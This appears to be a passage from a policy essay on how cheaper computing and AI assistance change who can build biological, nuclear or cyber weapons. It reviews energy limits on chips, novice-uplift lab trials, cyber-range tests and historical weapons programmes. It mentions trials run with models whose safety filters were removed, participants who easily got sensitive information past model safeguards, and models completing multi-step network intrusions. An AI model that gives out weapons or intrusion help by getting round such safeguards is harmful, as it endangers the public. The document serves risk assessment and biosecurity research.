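The electricity needed to run AI models already costs little. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts their energy use at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token of output, depending on model size. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens take between 1 and 20 cents of electricity. Epoch AI's record includes a model priced at 12 cents per million tokens in December 2024, so the prices of the cheapest services may already be near the cost of their electricity. If so, further large price drops would require chips or models that use less energy per token. This limit hardly matters to an attacker, though, because even 100 million tokens would take no more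 than $20 of electricity.

Access is different because the defender influences its cost. In the zero-day model, for example, more computing doesn't help an attacker once the defender has fixed every flaw. Attacking a machine with no network connection may require someone on site. So as computing gets cheaper, the minimum cost of attacking a well-kept system can rise, although the minimum cost of attacking neglected systems falls.

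### Computing power and AI

The cost of an AI capability is the number of operations it takes multiplied by the cost of each operation. The cost of each operation has a lower limit that physicists can estimate.

Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. This is Landauer's principle, and it sets a hard floor for any computer that discards information as it works. Practical chips need much more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient today's type of chip could become. They write the energy of one operation as

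E = Q × N + C × L × W × V^2

Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy for charging the wires, where C is the capacitance per unit length, L the average wire length, W the number of wires and V the voltage. For a transistor to store a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and even a simple multiplication needs at least about 30 switches.

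They repeatedly drew random values for each quantity from plausible ranges. The middle estimate is a chip about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, and the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency has doubled roughly every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, putting the floor for current technology near 10^−13 joules per operation. It reports that energy per operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to trillionths of a joule, but that this decline is already flattening. The H100 uses about seven times the floor at its peak speed, which would leave little room for improvement. The two estimates probably differ in what they count as an operation and in how much they allow designs to change.

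Ho and colleagues also show how the limit on chips' energy efficiency sets a minimum price for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000. If chips were free and used a 200th of the power, the same amount of computing would cost about $15. That is a little over 2,000 times cheaper than in 2023, and the price could fall further only if electricity became cheaper.

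In the basic model, a 2,000-fold fall in cost multiplies the number of capable actors by about 9,000, so this floor is too low to make a ban easy. The true floor could also be lower, because Ho and colleagues exclude analogue and optical designs, as well as reversible computing, which recovers much of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that neural networks tolerate errors, so they can run on less energy than reliable logic requires.

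*Photons = Tokens* calculates that current AI hardware uses 10^19 to 10^20 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each token. That minimum seems to account only for the information in the finished token, though a model performs about a trillion operations to produce one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as conceptual yardsticks, which seems right.

The capital cost of chip plants also sets a loose lower limit on prices. A plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and only a few companies can run one. This is a high barrier to making chips, but users pay only a tiny share of the plant's cost when they buy a chip or rent an hour of computing. Having so few plants makes it possible to control the supply of new chips, but it doesn't by itself keep prices high for customers or restrict chips already sold.

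No comparably precise minimum is known for the number of operations a capability needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is some evidence that the minimum is low. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computing power would match the brain. According to Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21.

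A single H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and, at 2023 prices, costs about 75 cents an hour over five years, including electricity. If Carlsmith's lower figure is right, one such chip has enough computing power for human-level performance, and hardware is no longer the main obstacle to making it cheap. If the upper figure is right, it would take a million of these chips, at a cost of $30 billion. On chips at Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit, the electricity would cost around $3 a year at the lower figure and $3 million a year at the upper figure.

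The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but developers may not find the software to achieve it, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. The brain also acquired its abilities through evolution and years of learning, and a developer has to pay for some substitute in training. However, a particular harmful capability may need much less computing than a whole brain performs, as AlphaFold's modest training cost suggests.

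### Automation and the soft floors

Advanced automation would reduce labour costs first, so its effect depends on labour's share of the total. If labour makes up 60 per cent of a project's cost and automation removes all of that, the total falls by a factor of 2.5, and in the basic model three times as many actors can afford the project. If labour makes up 95 per cent, the total falls by a factor of 20 and about 36 times as many actors can afford it. Automation could therefore lower the cost floor most in biology and cyberattacks, where skill is most of the cost, and least where an attacker needs large quantities of material.

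*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* suggests that AI and 3D printing could reduce the need for specialists and conspicuous factories in making nuclear weapons. Montgomery, a sceptic discussed in the paper, argues that states have struggled to absorb complex new technologies into their nuclear programmes. The paper replies that general-purpose AI is already in commercial use everywhere, so most states have people who know how to work with it. Kemp's finding partly supports both sides. AI might supply the expertise that a weak programme lacks, but a government that can't manage engineers may not manage an AI-run project well either.

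In a more extreme case, machines could build other machines with little human help. Equipment would then get cheaper along with labour, and many soft cost floors could fall towards the price of energy and raw materials. Nuclear weapons would still need kilograms of fissile material, and large chemical attacks would still need tonnes of poison, so controls on those materials would still restrain people. Some steps would also take time however much someone spent, because organisms grow at their own pace and software can't replace every physical test.

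Concealment might become easier too, since an automated project needs fewer people who could talk. If each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 33 per cent for a team of 40 and about 4 per cent for a team of four. But if the project depends on an AI service, the provider may notice what the project is doing.

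## Experiments on whether AI replaces expert skill

When the materials for a dangerous capability are easy to buy and the instructions are public, the remaining barrier is the skill to follow those instructions, much of which is tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which trains the hands and senses in ways that reading doesn't. If so, cheaper materials and freer information barely increase the number of people with the capability. But if an AI system can do the mentor's job, the only remaining barrier may be the price of using one.

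The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. As he explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, and Commoncog, a website on expertise, gives the examples of playing the guitar and riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal.

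Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and bodily knowledge, but not collective knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. A language model has absorbed a great deal of text, so it may supply relational knowledge that somebody wrote down. It can describe a bodily skill but can't practise it for the user, though a robot might. Collective knowledge looks hardest for AI to replace, and a secret weapons team would need some of it, for instance to judge which test results to trust.

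The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, so an experiment on a realistic task can't easily separate them, and they can feel alike to the learner. Collins began by studying scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser and needed contact with people who had already built one. Much of the knowledge they lacked was only relational. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some of the tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

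### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California began one of the earliest tests of how far public information can take a newcomer. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. Officials at the time worried about which unknown "Nth country" would get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined the project in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

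The National Security Archive (2025) uses declassified records to describe the rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified and get unclassified help with computing. They could communicate only in writing with the committee overseeing them, so that nobody revealed an answer by looking surprised.

After about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb small enough to fit in an aeroplane or a truck, in enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make it. They learned only after their last briefing at Livermore that it would have worked, with an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

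The experiment tested only weapon design, and nobody made any parts or obtained any plutonium. C. R. Henry estimated for the final report that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build, which is over half a billion dollars today, and $10 million a year to run, including several hundred salaries. Making the weapon would also have required practical skill with electronics and explosives.

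The participants were not typical, either. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded. Livermore selected its physicists strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also worked at a weapons laboratory and could use its library, and they reported possible security leaks there and in the open literature.

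Still, a single success shows that by 1967 a few very good physicists could design a bomb from public information. If AI let weaker physicists produce the same design, more people could complete that step, but the harder step, getting fissile material, would be as hard as before.

### Novices in the laboratory

Biology has no equivalent of fissile material, so lowering the skill barrier could matter much more there than for nuclear weapons. To measure directly how much AI helps, researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare the two groups' hands-on work.

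*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave five of them ChatGPT o1. The three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time.

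The comparison is weaker still after the second attempt, when the total with AI rose to four out of five. The paper gives a total of three out of five for the control group, but its counts (one success, then one more on the second attempt) add up to two. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the results don't show what a novice could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to separate the groups well. They recommended that future studies concentrate on how people use AI, since such trials will rarely be large enough for firm statistics.

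*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received a protocol or help from an expert, and the graders didn't know which group had produced each sample.

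| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The main result, in the first row, rests on five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the ratio between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to finish. Hong's team calculates that, at the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

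After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and those who mastered cell culture did so about six days sooner. The benefit is probably real but modest.

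In the earlier illustrative example, if success in the trial is a fair measure of ability, uplift of 1.4 increases the number of able actors about as much as ten months of falling costs do. Uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval, has about the same effect as two years and four months of falling costs. Either would be a one-time gain from one generation of models, so how quickly uplift grows from one generation to the next matters more. Nobody has repeated the trial to measure that growth.

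Small gains could also compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each step by 1.4 and the steps were independent, a ten-step project would be about 30 times as likely to succeed. The trial gives little sign of this. The model's estimate for completing the three core tasks is 1.32, while compounding a gain of 1.4 per task would give almost 3. The steps are probably not independent, since someone who succeeds at one task would be more likely to succeed at the next.

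Hong and colleagues' trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice, with or without AI, could produce a dangerous agent. It casts some doubt on the idea that tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, because more than half the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists normally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Video may convey somatic knowledge better than text.

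### Knowing and doing

Models of the same generation helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight sets of tasks also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four.

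The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also fairly small, with 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work. But the lower end of its interval for AI's effect is about as high as the upper end of the laboratory trial's.

The models alone often did better than novices using them. If the user is the limiting factor, better models might not help much until people learn to use them or the models need less from the user. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

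Several things could explain why a fourfold gain on benchmarks became a modest one in the lab. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that 40 per cent of participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier use didn't predict success in cell culture, and participants' belief that AI was helping them declined over the eight weeks. The traditional explanation is also possible, that novices knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

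The strength of that last explanation depends on how many participants really knew what to do. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the AI transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Hong trial for one task, molecular cloning. The task begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people with AI passed that step, but only 12 went on to complete the task. This looked like strong evidence that practical skill was the bottleneck.

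But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The models had often given incorrect advice. At the practical stage, 12 of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. If all 56 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 23 would have completed the task.

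That is probably too many, since people who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, some of what looked like a lack of skill was the result of bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, but this doesn't show how well people carry out the advice. No wet-lab trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the best measurement of practical uplift comes from models more than a year out of date.

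### Whether novices are the right people to test

Novices may be the wrong people to study. Even large uplift may not enable someone with no training to make a dangerous agent. A trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps, can recognise a wrong answer, and already knows how to handle the equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices for these reasons.

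Suppose that AI triples everyone's odds of completing a project. A trained person with a 20 per cent chance of success would then have a chance of about 43 per cent, and a novice's chance would rise from one in a million to three in a million. Suppose also that the trained group is the 180,000 or so frequent authors that Sotos counted, that everyone else in the world is a novice, and that people in both groups are equally likely to try. The trained group would then account for about 70 per cent of the added successes.

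If novices start from a higher chance, such as one in a thousand, they account for almost all of the added successes, because there are so many of them. The two groups contribute equally when a novice's starting chance is about one in 400,000. Nobody knows the true figure. The 5 or 6 per cent in the Hong trial is for simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, and the chance of completing a whole project must be far lower.

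A null result with novices is reassuring about the largest group of potential actors, but it provides little evidence about the group closest to succeeding. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI on cell culture. However, they excluded anyone with much experience, so the range was too narrow to settle the question.

There seems to be no published wet-lab trial of AI with experienced people. Such a trial would be expensive, because trained biologists are harder to recruit than novices and the tasks would have to be difficult enough to challenge them. Computer-based trials are easier to run. In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates its Mythos Preview model and reported that they wrote much better plans for dangerous scenarios than colleagues with only the internet, though reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic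 was testing its own product, and it measured the quality of plans, which AI also improved for novices.

No existing trial has taken a representative group of graduates through a whole project, so the trials can neither support nor rule out GovAI's assumption, described earlier, about how many more graduates could make a pathogen with AI's help.

### Machines that do the handwork

Automation could remove the need for manual skill. Some laboratories already use robots to pipette, move samples and run tests. Cloud laboratories sell this as a service, and customers send their instructions over the internet.

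*Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory in Boston. They asked an AI model to design experiments for producing a protein more cheaply, and robots carried them out. Over six months they ran more than 30,000 experiments and reported a 40 per cent reduction in cost compared with human work. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of Ginkgo's founders stress that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

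AI can also improve methods that people carry out by hand. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a standard cloning procedure 79 times more efficient, with human scientists doing the laboratory work. Higher efficiency doesn't remove any steps, but a person with clumsy technique who loses most of the product may still have enough.

Both projects had a clear number to improve, which most research lacks. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether AI agents can decide what to do next. They took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave the agents everything known at the time, and compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.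 One-sentence hints improved their answers, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't apply it.

This looks like the kind of judgement Collins would expect to be hard to write down. The evidence is thin, though. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company that wants to sell to the same market, and each agent attempted each task only once. They also reworked any task that proved trivially easy, which lowers the scores by design. Finally, a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one.

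Automation matters for a ban because it changes who controls the skill. Building a robotic laboratory is no easier for a hostile novice than learning to pipette, so automation helps only someone who can use another organisation's equipment. That organisation sees the order and can refuse it. A cloud laboratory could let weak actors skip several steps at once, but it also lets the operator check those steps in one place. This protection would weaken if capable laboratory robots became cheap enough to own.

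### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks require no handwork beyond typing, so the gap between knowing how to carry one out and being able to do it should be much narrower. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore mostly measures what a model can do by itself, rather than comparing people with and without AI. It uses cyber ranges, closed networks of computers built for practising attacks.

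One range imitates a company's network, and taking it over takes a chain of 32 steps. In results the institute published in March 2026, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the person running the model. In April, the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A second range, which imitates an industrial control system, was much harder for the models in the March study. The best averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

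The institute also tracks the models' time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task they can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. In late 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling about every eight months, and by early 2026 it had shortened the estimate to under five months.

These experiments test whether AI can replace skill outright, and for some attacks it now can. But the ranges had no defenders to notice and respond to intrusions, and setting off alarms had no consequences, though it might for an intruder in a real network. The institute's results therefore apply best to small, poorly defended networks. The institute could also run the models with few restrictions, whereas ordinary customers face the developer's safeguards. Where those safeguards hold, the number of actors able to carry out these attacks depends less on skill than on who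 can get unrestricted access to a model.

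## Weapons programmes and attacks: what held people back

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, had thousands of members and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The basic model would have counted it among the able actors. Yet it worked on biological weapons for several years and, as far as anyone knows, never hurt anyone with one. Such cases include difficulties that experiments leave out, because real programmes also had to recruit people, keep secrets and manage themselves.

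### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese authorities concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons, which had killed people, and paid less attention to its biological ones. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) supplied much of the missing information in *Aum Shinrikyo* by interviewing former leaders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries.

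In 1990 and 1993 the sect released what it hoped were biological weapons, with no known casualties. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks biological weapons were harder for the sect to make than chemical ones because biology takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect's lead biologist had trained in a different branch of biology from the one the work required.

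The sect's organisation made matters worse. Its top leaders did much of the work themselves, even driving the trucks, and they exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. The sect also avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of leaving a trail.

In 1990 the police, who were not looking for weapons, arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992. Danzig's team calls the police pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax", but that pursuit interrupted the weapons work several times.

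Bleek finds so many obstacles that the Aum sect would probably have failed at a later one if it had passed the first. But he thinks its bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. Aum also went back to biological weapons after repeated failures.

Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread a biological weapon through the air, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one trained insider did more harm with a biological agent than Aum, which had millions to spend.

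According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted in the years after Aum that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on that scale followed.

### State biological programmes

States have more money than sects and can train people for decades. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that even states need more than information and experts, because success also depends on how a programme organises and manages its work.

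In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws partly on interviews that she and a colleague held with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She says the leading civilian virologists at a Soviet institute opened in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them. Her American interviewees, who had nobody to learn from, said they took about two decades. She adds that expertise with one agent transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails and switches agents more or less starts again.

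By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded, and neither fully. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) summarise her explanation in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. Frequent reorganisation, poor coordination and low priority held back the American programme. Rigid planning, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to value correct procedure over results and sometimes to fake them.

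But the Soviet Union still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, which is hard to call a limited success. Bad organisation seems to have been an obstacle that a superpower could overcome by tolerating enormous waste, but a sect could not.

Secrecy also makes weapons work harder in ways that a budget would not show. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that covert programmes keep their people apart, so someone with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. Their leaders also favour loyal staff over competent ones. Iraq replaced capable scientists with trusted ones, and a dentist at one point ran one of South Africa's facilities.

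During the Cold War, Western physicists did not believe the measurements that Soviet colleagues reported for the quality of sapphire. A British group persisted only after a Soviet scientist visited its laboratory and showed how he did it, and it took them about a year to match his results. Knowing that something is possible keeps people trying. If the same holds for weapons, the first success may help others succeed sooner, even if nobody shares a design.

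Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI or other new tools will remove these barriers soon. New tools bring new problems, she says, and only an experienced user can tell whether a failure comes from the tool or from their own mistake. She does not rule out that AI could one day help, and she wants analysts to ask by how much and for whom. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that she is too optimistic in thinking that progress in biotechnology won't drastically erode the barriers. Eden asked in 2016 whether her claims would still hold with new gene-editing methods. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases can't be used to settle this because they all date from the twentieth century.

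### Nuclear projects that took longer

There are more nuclear projects to study, and most of the successful ones can be dated clearly by their first test. Hymans counts 17 projects in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* in which a country's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

| Project began | Projects | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
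| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

If better technology decided the outcome, later projects should have been quicker and more successful. Yet all seven early projects are among the ten successes, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 160 if the starting date made no difference. The 17-year average for the later successes is much less reliable, because it comes from only three projects, which took South Africa five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Hymans calls lists of past projects quite unreliable, but says other lists show the same trends.

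In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that neither inexperience nor lack of money explains why later nuclear weapons projects slowed down or failed. Most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they began. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote that a hundred million dollars was enough to become a nuclear power, but Iraq spent about ten times that and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The countries that failed had on average been richer per head at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty some credit, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, when projects had already been slowing down for two decades.

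Hymans's own explanation is how the programmes were managed. He argues that scientists and engineers work well when they control their own work and can tell their superiors the truth. In countries where one leader dominates weak institutions, that leader can easily interfere, and tends to interfere more the more he wants the bomb. China was poor and in turmoil but still tested a bomb nine years after starting its programme. Hymans attributes this to the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, who shielded his experts from politics. Yugoslavia had no such manager. A Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013) attributes Yugoslavia's failure to poor organisation and the loss of scientists to the West.

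Some of the failures had causes other than poor management. South Korea gave up its programme under American pressure, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and the 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's project. Counting all of these as management failures would exaggerate how much management matters. Iraq is still fairly good evidence for Hymans's argument, because its project had made so little progress after almost a decade.

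### Kemp's case and how to reconcile the two

The history of the centrifuge leads Kemp to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. The technology had not advanced since the early years, while countries' own industries had improved. He told MIT News that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that today's controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

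Kemp would keep export controls because they still make it harder to get better centrifuges or follow other routes to the bomb, and they add to the problems of badly run programmes. But he thinks governments should mainly address the reasons countries want nuclear weapons.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Kemp asks whether a country can build a centrifuge, while Hymans measures how long a whole weapons project takes. They also study different countries. Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Hymans counts only countries that had decided to build a bomb, and after 1970 many of those had weak institutions.

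An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose that 100 countries have the industry to build a bomb, but ten of them are too badly run to manage the project. If each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance of trying and each of the other 90 has a 1 per cent chance, about 85 per cent of attempts will come from the ten, so most attempts would fail even though 90 of the 100 countries could succeed.

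Some disagreement remains. Kemp expects weak institutions to hold back only a small subset of the countries that try in future, while Hymans thinks poor management is the usual case. Settling it would require comparing early and late projects in countries with similar institutions. If technology has made the work easier, the well-run late projects should be faster than the well-run early ones. South Africa's five years fit that pattern, but it is a single case.

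If this reconciliation is right, nuclear restraint has lasted because the countries that could easily build a bomb have mostly not been the ones that wanted one. The falling cost of centrifuges has hardly tested that restraint. If a well-run industrial country decided it wanted a bomb, neither Kemp nor Hymans would expect technical difficulty to stop it for long.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for a European enrichment consortium. He took the technology to Pakistan and later ran a network that sold it abroad. Wood, Glaser and Kemp trace the technology's spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008).

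Libya bought the most complete package, a kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant and blueprints for a bomb. It made almost no progress and gave up in 2003. International inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iran and North Korea did far better with technology from the same source. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working plant.

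How much the network helped therefore depended heavily on what the buyer already had. A ready-made kit lets a country skip several steps in Sandberg and Nelson's model, but Libya could not manage the rest. The network probably saved years for Iran and North Korea, which had engineers and kept working for decades. A market in ready-made weapons technology may thus help well-organised buyers much more than rich ones.

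### Whether people can forget a weapon

If a lack of skill holds weapons programmes back, it should also be possible to lose that skill once it has been acquired. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

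The evidence comes from history and from the recollections of weapons designers. According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

Hymans's dates fit their argument too. The United States took three years to build the first bomb. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project, took four, and Britain, whose scientists had worked on it, took six. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union and Britain had less money and were not under the pressure of a world war.

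In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make one warhead material, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. The agency had money, laboratories and old samples to work from, and it recovered the skill after years of work and tens of millions of dollars in spending.

The cost of a capability can rise if people stop practising it, something one would not guess from the price records for DNA and computing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the gradual loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Hymans thinks neglect might bring about disarmament where treaties have not, if governments came to see the bomb as old-fashioned and cut the budgets of the people who maintain it.

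After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its biological weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, so that they wouldn't go to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supported the payments at the time. She later found that at some institutes whole teams held the knowledge together, and that keeping those teams together had preserved their weapons expertise.

Forgetting how to make weapons gives only limited protection. Skills that civilian industry uses every day won't be forgotten, and the Nth Country Experiment showed that good physicists can redo the design work from public sources. Forgetting is also slow, and governments that still have weapons programmes have strong reasons to pass their skills on.

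### Guns, drones and hacking

Low prices have clearly widened use in some fields, such as home-made guns. In 2013 an American group published plans for a plastic pistol that a 3D printer could make. More capable designs followed, one of which has turned up among rebels in Myanmar. The number of suspected home-made guns that police asked the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to trace rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to more than 27,000 in 2023.

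Part of that rise came from police learning to recognise and report such guns. Most of them seem to have come from kits of nearly finished parts rather than from printers, and they still make up only a few per cent of the guns that the bureau traces. In a country with many factory-made guns, a home-made one mostly lets its owner avoid the paperwork. Home-made guns can matter more where guns are scarce, as in Japan, where the man who killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 had built his own weapon. They can also be unreliable. Those of a man who attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle in 2019 jammed repeatedly, though he still killed two people.

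Armed groups took up small drones faster. Islamic State was dropping explosives from shop-bought models in Iraq by 2017. In Mexico, the defence ministry counted five drone attacks with explosives by criminal groups in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. The 2020 figure may be low because the ministry had only begun to count, but the number still more than doubled between 2021 and 2022.

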